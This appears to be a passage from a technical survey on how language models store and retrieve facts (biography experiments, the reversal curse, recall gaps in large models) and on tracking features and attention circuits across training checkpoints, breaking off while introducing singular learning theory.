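Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the first kind of failure with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gives facts such as the person's birth date, university and employer. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

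| What the model read about each person | Correct answers, second group |
|---|---|
| One biography, standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings, standard order | 41% |
| One wording in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, standard order, with questions about the first group mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

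The model in the first row could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered few questions about them correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Neither using a model five times as large nor training for 1,350 passes through the text solved this problem.

Allen-Zhu and Li found out why by training linear classifiers, called probes, to read each fact from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the model that saw one fixed biography per person, a probe's accuracy at predicting the employer was only 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had attached "Meta Platforms" to everything that came before it, roughly as the employer of whoever was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton and studied communications at MIT. A question that mentions only the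 name leaves out those other details. In the model that read five shuffled rewordings, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models only a name, probe accuracy closely tracked the accuracy on questions.

When questions were mixed in from the start, the model first learned the answers for people in the first group from the questions, then connected those answers to the people's biographies, and only later became able to answer questions about the second group. But in Howe and Wingate's biography test, adding questions in the usual way reduced recall of the biographies.

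How a model stores a fact also depends on the rest of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. The passages that state a fact are therefore not enough to predict whether it will be retrievable.

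### Learning to answer before learning the fact

A model can also associate a fact with the right name and still fail to recall it on most prompts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, mainly with Pythia-410M. They first trained one copy of the model on 1,000 invented capitals written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and another copy on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies on the same 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

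Both models then completed the statements for more than 99% of the new capitals they were tested on. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form absent from both models' training, the statement-only model scored 0.0% and the other model scored 97.7%. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, average accuracy on two new forms was still 94.4%, compared with 1.2% for training on statements alone. Using wrong capitals in the first stage still gave 68.1%. The model had learned a way of retrieving facts that also worked for facts it learned later.

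Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the activations at the last token before the answer. Replacing these activations in a failing list prompt with those from the matching statement raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. Using activations from a statement about a different country raised it to 95.1%, and adding one fixed direction raised it to 92.1%. The opposite replacement, from list prompt to statement, reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. The weights held the facts all along, and the form of the prompt determined whether the model retrieved them. The behaviour was therefore context-bound even though the facts had a single store, a possibility that the Alexandria example allowed for.

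These models were small, each fact was one sentence long, and practice with several question forms didn't help with every new form. For prompts such as "X's capital is", accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%. The experiment still provides a useful way to test why a question fails. If activations from a successful prompt about something else restore the answer, the model has stored the fact but the question didn't reach it. They probably wouldn't restore it in Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models, since a better way of asking helps little when the name alone doesn't lead to the fact.

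### Recall in the largest models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They consider it an open question whether internal measures of storage are reliable, partly because of Hase and colleagues' results, so they used behaviour alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it after reading the passage before it in the article, either by completing the next sentence or by answering a question. A fact counted as known if the model could answer four questions without the passage, two in the same direction as the article and two reversed.

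The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to produce between a quarter and a third of them when answering without reasoning first. Scale helped mainly with encoding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

The standard for "known" is stricter, requiring four successes out of four, while "encoded" requires only one out of two. On the two forward questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so the gap remains but is smaller than in the headline figures. A passage of about a hundred words might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues selected facts that should be hard to guess.

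Rarity matters more for recall than for encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Wording had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. Two differences may explain the apparent conflict with Jang and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues compared one full question with another, and large models have presumably been trained on many questions. That kind of training removed most of the failures in the small models.

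When models built to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions need no chain of inference, so the reasoning probably helps the models retrieve the fact rather than work it out.

### Facts that work in one direction

Suppose a model learns from the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", about an invented person and film. It can then say what Daphne Barrington directed. But when asked for the name of the film's director, it is no more likely to give her name than random words. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models on many such sentences, named this *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their experiment.

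This is probably because a language model is trained to predict each token from those before it. The name comes before the film in the sentence, so training on it teaches the model to produce the film from the name, but not the name from the film. In terms of ROME's lookup table, the name is a key and the film is part of its value, and the table doesn't automatically let the model find a key from its value.

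Experiments with other training methods support this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare. However, training a model on the text on both sides of a gap doesn't guarantee that it can answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to fill in masked words in their biographies, and it failed on most questions unless the answer was a single word or several independent words.

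The effect is milder in large models. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts in the reversed direction, 9 points fewer than in the forward direction, and reasoning reduced the gap to 2 points. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions but have more trouble recalling it in reverse. But a model can also choose the right answer from a list by using the forward association. If "Daphne Barrington" is among the options, it can recall her film and check whether it matches the one in the question. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the reverse association.

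### Combining facts learned apart

Models can nevertheless connect information from separate documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city given only a code name. No document identified the city, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris. Jang and colleagues caution that models use facts learned this way only under some prompts.

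A question with two steps, such as "In which city is Anya's employer based?", is a stricter test, because the model has to retrieve the employer and then use it to retrieve the city. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies allow this test because each employer has one city and the biographies state both. In a model trained on five rewordings of each biography, with full names but with the facts in a fixed order, a probe placed before any of the facts predicted the first token of the employer with 98.1% accuracy, but the first token of the employer's city with only 58.8% accuracy. Once the text had named the employer, accuracy for the city was 99.9%. The model had learned each person's employer and each employer's city, but often did not combine the two facts when it processed the person's name.

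Shuffling the sentences raised the figure for the city to 99.7%. In shuffled biographies the city sometimes comes before the employer, which can train the model to link the city directly to the name. A correct answer to a two-step question may therefore come from this third stored fact rather than from combining the other two.

### How recall forms during training

Zucchet and colleagues tracked how a model with 44 million weights learned invented biographies, testing it on sentences it had not seen. The model first learned, quickly, how common each birthplace or employer was. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level of a model that has those frequencies but no information about individuals, which for 100 equally common employers would be $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. It started to learn who worked where only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

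Performance didn't improve during the plateau, but when the model was about to state a fact, its attention to the person's name increased steadily. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models from scratch using attention patterns from a saved checkpoint of an earlier model. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention had concentrated on words such as "works for" instead of the name. Until attention links the answer to the name, errors in the answer do little to correct the MLPs that process the name, so the model can't store much in them.

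The plateau is shorter when some people appear in the training data more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the $i$-th person proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so everyone appears equally often when $\alpha = 0$. The plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. But the model then learns the rarest people slowly, so the best mixture depends on how long training lasts. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later worked better than keeping one mixture throughout. Schäfer and colleagues found that an uneven mixture also encouraged sharing between their cloned vocabularies, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

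Stored facts are more fragile than the circuit that retrieves them. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the damage was in the MLPs. Inspecting only the attention heads would therefore have missed the loss.

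In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make a similar division for language models trained on ordinary text. They distinguish between forming a circuit that can read information from the context, storing a fact in the weights, and using the right source when several are available. They took 512 facts that a model with 1.5 billion weights could recall in isolation but not in running text, and trained the model further. They then tested it on a kind of text not used in that training. The model preferred the right answer to a competing one for 93.4% of the facts after practice in using them, 84.0% after more practice in storing them, and 82.0% after training on unrelated facts.

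A second experiment applied all three kinds of training to a model with 350 million weights. Chen and colleagues first arranged the early training text to help the reading circuit form, then taught the model 640 facts, and finally used other facts to train it to answer from a passage or from its memory, as instructed. For each of the 640 facts, the passage contradicted what the model had learned, and the model had to answer correctly under both instructions.

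| Training | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 5.26% |
| Without the early arrangement | 3.39% |
| Without paired examples of the two instructions | 3.18% |
| With other facts in place of the 640 | 1.41% |
| Ordinary training throughout | 0.99% |

Each stage helped, which supports the division, but even the full sequence failed on about 95% of the pairs. The test also used the same instruction wording as training. In related experiments with the larger model, the skill did not transfer reliably to new wordings.

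## Following internal structure through training checkpoints

Zucchet and colleagues could follow recall through training because they knew beforehand which attention pattern to measure. Researchers usually don't know what to measure when they want to find out which features a model has formed by a given checkpoint and what happens to them later. They can train a sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint, but the resulting dictionaries have no shared labels for matching features across checkpoints.

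Researchers need a rule for when two latents are the same feature before they can say that a feature appeared, lasted or vanished between checkpoints. They can't match latents by number, because the numbering depends on the autoencoder's seed. Latent 500 might be active on plural nouns in the dictionary for step 1,000 and on chemical formulas in the dictionary for step 10,000, where plural nouns may activate latent 12,031, two narrower latents, or none. Comparing directions isn't enough either, because the model's activations change between checkpoints, and the direction for plural nouns at step 1,000 may represent nothing at step 10,000.

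### Two ways to keep track of a feature

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, identify a feature by the tokens on which it is active. They train a separate autoencoder at every checkpoint and run all of them on the same 20,000 tokens. For latent $u$ at one checkpoint and latent $v$ at the next, they compute the correlation

$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(a_v(s)-\bar a_v)}{\lVert a_u-\bar a_u\rVert\,\lVert a_v-\bar a_v\rVert},$$

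where $a_u(s)$ is the activity of $u$ on token $s$ and $\bar a_u$ is its average. An algorithm then pairs the latents one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and rejects pairs with $r$ below 0.5. If two latents have activities of (3, 0, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 0, 2) on four tokens, their correlation is 1 and they match, however different their directions are. A latent without a partner counts as born at the later checkpoint or dead after the earlier one.

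A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary, because it is one dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. In the version that Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used in *Crosscoding Through Time*, the same text runs through every checkpoint $c$, which gives activations $x_c$, and the crosscoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W_{\text{dec}}^{c}f+b_{\text{dec}}^{c}.$$

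There is one shared list of latent values $f$ but a separate decoder for each checkpoint. Latent 500 is therefore the same latent throughout, while its decoder direction can turn, grow or shrink. Training minimises

$$\sum_c\lVert x_c-\hat x_c\rVert^2+\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}\rVert .$$

The second term penalises the length of each latent's direction at each checkpoint. A long direction at a checkpoint that lacks the feature would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shortens it. The lengths therefore show roughly when a feature is present. For two checkpoints, the usual measure is the later length divided by the sum of both. Lengths of 0.2 and 1.8 give 0.9, which means the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint, while a value near 0.5 means both have it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to compare a model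 before and after fine-tuning. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow features in an image model that learns one task after another, and warns that the latents are not ground truth.

Both methods define a feature by what it responds to and let its direction change. A feature that gradually widened from "women" to all plural nouns could therefore be counted as two. With separate dictionaries, a feature can also seem to disappear just because one autoencoder failed to find it. A crosscoder pools evidence from all its checkpoints, so a latent can be active on a text because of the late checkpoint alone. Ge and colleagues reduced this problem with a gate, which He, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Read Out*. A latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its value multiplied by the length of its direction there exceeds a learned threshold. With a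 value of 2 and a threshold of 1, a latent is off at a checkpoint where its direction has length 0.1 and on at one where it has length 0.8.

### From word fragments to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of three open models, Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints around when accuracy or activations changed most. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from chance, about 50%, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. One crosscoder for this model covers the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

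The length of a direction shows that a feature is present, but not that it matters for agreement. For each latent and checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would change if the latent were set to zero, then calculated each of the three checkpoints' share of the total effect. A latent for the word ending "-ans" has shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most early on. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people has shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions has 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, detectors for particular word fragments lost influence and detectors for grammatical classes gained it. Influential new latents kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off, so a model can keep changing internally while its test score stays steady.

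Bayazit and colleagues' study of BLOOM-1B bears on the question of separate copies. For each of six languages, they listed the ten latents with the largest effect on number agreement. The lists overlapped moderately at 6 billion training tokens, slightly less at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and considerably more at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared less with the others, and most of what Hindi shared was punctuation. The researchers conclude that language-specific features merge into common ones as training continues. Their examples support this only weakly, because latents for relative pronouns and for the word "boss" in several languages had about as much effect at 6 billion tokens as later. The overlap counts are better evidence, but they concern grammar rather than the kind of facts that Gaber and colleagues' models failed to share.

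These results depend on gradient estimates rather than direct ablations, and on people's descriptions of what each latent detects. The crosscoders also lose some information. Replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions usually raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart.

He and colleagues applied a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They studied the readout, the matrix at the end of the model with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the final activations. Because each row belongs to a known token, the researchers could fit one dictionary to all rows at 32 checkpoints without running any text through the model. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. They compared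 this peak with versions of the data in which they shifted each measure in time separately. The peak stood out in all three Pythia models (p = 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04), but a similar early peak in OLMo-2-7B did not (p = 0.12).

A test without the dictionary gave a similar point in training. He and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a token's row whether the word belongs to a category such as animals. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy over 35 categories rose from 0.499 at the start of training, where chance is 0.5, to 0.874 at the end. All 35 categories had become readable by step 1,000.

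Counts of features that appear and then fade are less reliable, because they can depend almost entirely on whether the study includes nearly untrained checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout features grew early and then decayed, but the figure was 0.02% when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256.

### About fifty features that last

Stecher and colleagues make the strongest claim about early structure. They trained autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, and linked matching latents into chains. A feature counts as persistent if its chain covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 such features, compared with 2,408 active latents at the end of training, and the larger had 49, compared with 4,114. Of these persistent features, 37 in the smaller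 model and 29 in the larger already existed at step 1,000, when the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats. Its final loss was about 2.9. They propose that the first 1% of training fixes a "scaffold" and that the rest of training refines and extends it.

The definition guarantees part of this result. A feature has to exist by step 40,000 to last for four of the six checkpoints, so no later feature can qualify, however important it becomes. Stecher and colleagues also report that a stricter rule strengthens the pattern, since every feature that lasts through all six checkpoints existed at step 1,000. That rule guarantees this, because step 1,000 is the first checkpoint. The more informative finding is that new features appeared about 40 times less often per step after the first 1,000 steps. The number of persistent features also varied by no more than 12% when the researchers repeated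 the analysis from other random starting values.

Features that respond to many different tokens lasted longest. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Broad features may be more durable, but they may also be easier to match. A narrow latent can be active on as few as 100 of the 20,000 tokens, so a small difference between two dictionaries could push the correlation below 0.5. Such differences are likely because each autoencoder was trained on at most 256,000 tokens, whereas Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 400 million.

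The dictionaries failed altogether in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents there fell from 612 to 39, and no persistent feature remained. Replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing it with its average. Training the autoencoder ten times as long made almost no difference. The model's loss kept falling smoothly through this period, so something in the layer changed that the loss did not show.

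To relate later features to persistent ones, Stecher and colleagues checked whether the tokens that activate a narrow feature mostly activate a broader one too. At the end of training, following these links connected 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger to a persistent feature, up from 31% and 23% at step 1,000. They infer that new features specialise in some of the tokens that old ones already respond to. The links don't form a hierarchy of concepts, however. One persistent feature responds to sentence openers such as "Although" and "However", and the features beneath it include fragments before slashes, hashtags and assorted function words. In 99.6% of the links between persistent features, the two features shared fewer than half of their strongest tokens.

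The researchers then ablated the persistent features in all four layers at once. For comparison, they ablated a similar number of "roots", features that also stood above at least ten narrower ones but had not persisted, and a similar number of "leaves", features with nothing beneath them, matched for how often they are active. The figures are increases in loss, in nats, with 95% intervals.

| Ablated features | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
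|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Stecher and colleagues report a contrast of about 91 to 1 between persistent features and leaves in Pythia-160M, but that ratio has little meaning because its denominator is indistinguishable from zero. In Pythia-410M, the contrast is 0.52 to 0.24, or about 2 to 1, and ablating leaves does more damage than ablating non-persistent roots. The best-supported comparison is between persistent features and other roots in Pythia-410M, where the persistent features matter almost four times as much. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the same comparison overlap widely.

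In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 persistent features respond to such things as broken characters, pieces of Chinese characters and separators in web pages. Ablating those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, although the interval is very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Ablating the other 32, which have a recognisable meaning, raised it by 0.001. So the part of the scaffold that the smaller model depends on seems to process the raw form of text, and we can learn little from it about how the model organises knowledge.

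### Predicting at step 1,000 which features will last

Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict from step 1,000 alone which features would be persistent. They used a logistic regression on six properties of each feature's activity, the most useful of which was how broadly the feature responds. It achieved an AUC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen feature that will last a higher score than a randomly chosen feature that won't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.80 means the predictor ranks four out of five such pairs correctly.

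In practice, a forecaster has to find the lasting features among all the active ones, without being given such pairs. At step 1,000, the smaller model had 3,198 active features, of which 37, or 1.2%, would last. With an AUC of 0.80, a feature that will last has on average a fifth of the other 3,161 ranked above it, or about 630. Only 4 of the 37 highest-scoring features lasted, though that is about nine times as many as random picks would contain. About 17 of the top 370 lasted, so to find nearly half of the lasting features, a researcher would have to examine more than a tenth of all active features, and about 95% of those examined would be false alarms.

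AUC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are, which makes it useful for comparing predictors but hides this problem. If half of all features were persistent, a predictor with the same AUC would give fairly good forecasts. When positive cases are rare, a report should also give the precision, the share of picks that are right, as Stecher and colleagues do.

The predictor can't find the 14 persistent features that appeared after step 1,000. The researchers also trained and tested it on features from the same finished run, holding out a fifth at a time, so they had to know the outcome for most features to predict the rest. When they held out a whole layer instead, the AUC was still between 0.74 and 0.79. A real forecast would require fitting the predictor on one training run and applying it to a new one. Much of the predictor's success comes from breadth alone, so any better method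 would have to beat the simple rule that broad features persist.

### The same ability in different heads

Attention heads keep their positions throughout training, so researchers don't need to match them between checkpoints. Layer 4, head 4 is the same part of the network at every checkpoint, and researchers only need to determine what it does. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model.

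Xu's test uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. A head passes if, at the second A, its attention to B is at least 50 times its average attention to other positions. The heads that pass at the end of training make up the final circuit, and Xu asked how early the same test would have found them.

| Model | Heads in final circuit | Two thirds found after | All found after |
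|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens (2.0% of training) | 80 billion (27%) |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion (0.3%) | 3,048 billion (100%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 41 billion (0.8%) | 1,677 billion (33%) |

Most of the final circuit is thus identifiable after roughly 1% of training, although "two thirds" means two heads out of three. (Two thirds of four isn't a whole number, and Xu's wording suggests two heads there as well.)

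When the circuit first appears, the test can't show which heads will stay in it, because it also picks out heads that later drop out. Xu compared the heads that passed at that point with those that passed at the end, and the Jaccard overlap was only 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at first gave B 165 and 156 times the baseline attention, but by the end they gave it only 3 times and 1 time the baseline. In OLMo, no heads dropped out, and the overlap was low because others joined.

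Xu ablated the heads that had dropped out to see whether the model still needed them. In Pythia, three of these heads had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text. Ablating them lowered accuracy on the repeated pairs by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no harmful effect at the end of training. In OLMoE, one former induction head now attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is a step the circuit needs. Although this head no longer passed the test, ablating it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Ablating another OLMoE head, which had never passed, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The test therefore misses some heads that the model already needs, and a head that passes may stop mattering later in training.

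A possible earlier sign is a rise in the number of independent directions a head's output spreads over, which Xu measured. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this number jumped from 2.6 to 27 by about 0.5 billion tokens, but the head didn't pass the induction test until 6.3 billion. All ten final induction heads across the three models showed a rise at or before the checkpoint where they passed the test. Heads with other functions also show this rise, so it can be used to detect that a head is specialising but not to predict its function.

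Each model comes from a single training run, and Xu expects that other runs would use different heads. In all three models the ability appeared early and stayed while its heads changed, the kind of drift Barez and colleagues describe.

### Overlap before any training

Han and colleagues found that tasks in the same domain share more of their top neurons, but they did not measure this overlap in an untrained copy of the same model. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) does so for a few tasks. Li and Li trained Pythia-410M from scratch and ran attribution patching after every step for roughly the first 0.1% of a normal Pythia run. For each of 14 tasks, they took the top 1% of neurons (983) and computed the fraction shared by two tasks. Their percentages are not comparable with Han and colleagues' Jaccard overlaps for the top 0.1%.

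The main result concerns two tasks on agreement between a determiner and its noun, one with regular nouns ("this book", "these books") and one with irregular nouns ("this woman", "these women"). At step 0, with random weights, the two tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons, compared with the 1% expected for two random lists. Li and Li also used a stricter baseline, the average overlap between each of these tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun ("these old books"). This baseline was 4.2% after one step, so the overlap at step 0 was 3.6 times as high.

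Part of the explanation is probably that the prompts in both tasks end in "this" or "these". In Pythia, each layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel, so the first layer's MLP receives only the embedding of the current token. Its neurons must therefore react identically to the switch from "this" to "these" in both tasks, whatever the weights are. When the prompts end in an adjective, the last word is the same in both, so these neurons can't react at all. Consistent with this, Li and Li found that the first layer's attribution was exactly zero for the adjective task, whereas about 40% of the top neurons for the other two tasks were in that layer. However, Li and Li, who leave the mechanism open, also found that the first layer still contributed when they inserted a random word between determiner and noun, which fits this explanation only if the inserted words differed between the two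 prompts.

The overlap then rose in two sudden jumps during training. It stayed between 13% and 16% until step 18, rose by 6.7 percentage points in a single step, fluctuated, and rose by another 15.4 points between steps 79 and 80, to over 50%. A second run had similar jumps at steps 23–25 and 74–75. The second jump is 20 times the typical fluctuation in the quiet period before step 18, but only 6 times the fluctuation over the whole run. Even after the jumps, many neurons kept entering and leaving the shared set, while a core of 165 belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80. This turnover resembles that among Xu's attention heads.

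This is a small preprint about one grammatical construction in two runs of one model. The two tasks with the large overlap are nearly the same, so their convergence is little evidence of whether language separates from physical or social reasoning. For almost the whole period, the physical reasoning tasks shared about as much with other domains as with each other, as expected of tasks the model has not yet begun to learn. Li and Li take this as evidence that modules form only where the model is learning, but a few hundred million tokens are too few to test that idea.

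The measurement at step 0 is still useful. If two tasks share 15% of their top neurons both before and after training, training has not increased their overlap, even though it is fifteen times what random lists would be expected to give. Only the change since step 0 is evidence of learned organisation. The baseline has to use the same architecture, prompts and list length, and it has to be measured separately for each pair of tasks, because Li and Li's pairs ranged from about 3% to 15% before any training. An untrained copy is easy to make, as it needs only random weights. Features need the same check, since roughly a third of Stecher and colleagues' persistent features were already weakly active at step 0.

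### Readable before it has an effect

Stecher and colleagues observed that what a persistent feature responds to is largely settled by step 1,000, but its decoder direction, which determines its effect on the prediction, keeps changing long afterwards. When they replaced the persistent features' directions in the finished models with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they ablated the features. The exact figures mean little, because a wrong direction adds noise as well as removing the right signal. Still, a feature can evidently exist well before the rest of the model can use it as it eventually will.

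He and colleagues found a clearer case in the readout. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scores "is" higher than "are". Applying the final model's readout to the same activations reverses the order. They also compared three ways of reading whether a subject is singular or plural from Pythia-6.9B's final activations: a probe, the model's own readout, and the best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint. By step 512, the probe was close to perfect, while both readouts were still at chance.

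For example, suppose the final activations are (0, 1) for a plural subject and (0, −1) for a singular one, and the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is" equals (1, 0). This difference has an inner product of zero with both activations, so the readout gives "are" and "is" equal scores, yet a probe along (0, 1) separates the two subjects perfectly. The model starts to answer correctly once training turns either the activations or the rows so that the direction separating the subjects aligns with the difference between the rows. Probes trained only on the words of the prompt stayed near chance, so a classifier could not simply read the information from the input.

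How fast the readout learns affects when an ability appears. He et al. trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a rate 16 times as high, the typical readout feature peaked at step 32 instead of step 128, and the gap between probe and output closed sooner. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest version's loss was 2.08 nats below the slowest version's, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. They ran each setting only once, but two early checkpoints can still perform very differently on a test because of the readout alone.

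In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested when a property that can be read from a model's activations can also be used to change its output. Xun studied six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints and on four kinds of task. Xun trained a probe to read the answer to each task from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured whether the model's answer shifted. From step 1,000 on, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 at every size. In the 12-billion-weight model, the AUC of the output rose from 0.52 to above 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Adding the direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. It made answers worse in four combinations at early checkpoints and better in one, but about two of the 48 would show a clear effect by chance.

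Xun's result is weaker evidence than He and colleagues' result. The earliest checkpoint in Xun's study is step 1,000, so the study doesn't show whether the probes would have done equally well on an untrained network. If they would have, they may be detecting little more than the wording of the prompts. A direction that works well for a probe also need not work well for an edit. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the fixed direction that restored recall came from activations that produced correct answers, not from a probe. Xun's standard edit stayed the same size throughout, while the component along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold, so the edit became relatively weaker. However, Xun reports that larger edits did not help either. By the criteria Xun set in advance, the tests of whether control emerges steadily with training or scale were indeterminate, and a replication on OLMo-2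 counted as weak.

A developer who tests only an early checkpoint's answers can miss information that its activations already contain, so a probe compared against an untrained baseline may give an earlier warning. But the probe's success doesn't show whether or when the model will use that information. If ablating the corresponding direction at that stage doesn't change the output, that doesn't show the direction is harmless, because the parts of the model that will use it may not have formed yet.

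## Measuring development through the loss landscape

Xu could date the formation of induction heads because a test for them already existed. Singular learning theory provides a measure that researchers can use without knowing which structure to look for. It describes how freely a trained model's weights could vary without making its predictions worse, and it often changes when new structure forms. Most work applying this measure to language models comes from the research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators.

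### Many weight settings with the same behaviour

A network with two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, turns an input $x$ into $abx$. If the correct output is $6x$, the weights (2, 3) are right, but so is every other pair whose product is 6, such as (1, 6) or (4, 1.5). A network that computes $ax+by$ from two inputs and should output $2x+3y$ is right only with the weights (2, 3). Both networks have two weights and can fit the data perfectly, but the data determine only the product $ab$ in the first and both weights in the second. The weights of a large network, like those of the first network here, can change without changing the output, but in a great many directions.

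Singular learning theory measures the freedom by volume. Choose a small number $\epsilon$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around the trained weights $w^*$ in which the loss is less than $\epsilon$ above its minimum. In the second network this region is roughly a disc. The loss rises with the square of the distance, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the area. In the first network the region is a strip along the curve $ab=6$. Only its width shrinks, so halving $\epsilon$ divides the area by $\sqrt2$. The local learning coefficient is the number of halvings of volume for each halving of $\epsilon$:

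$$\lambda(w^*)=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

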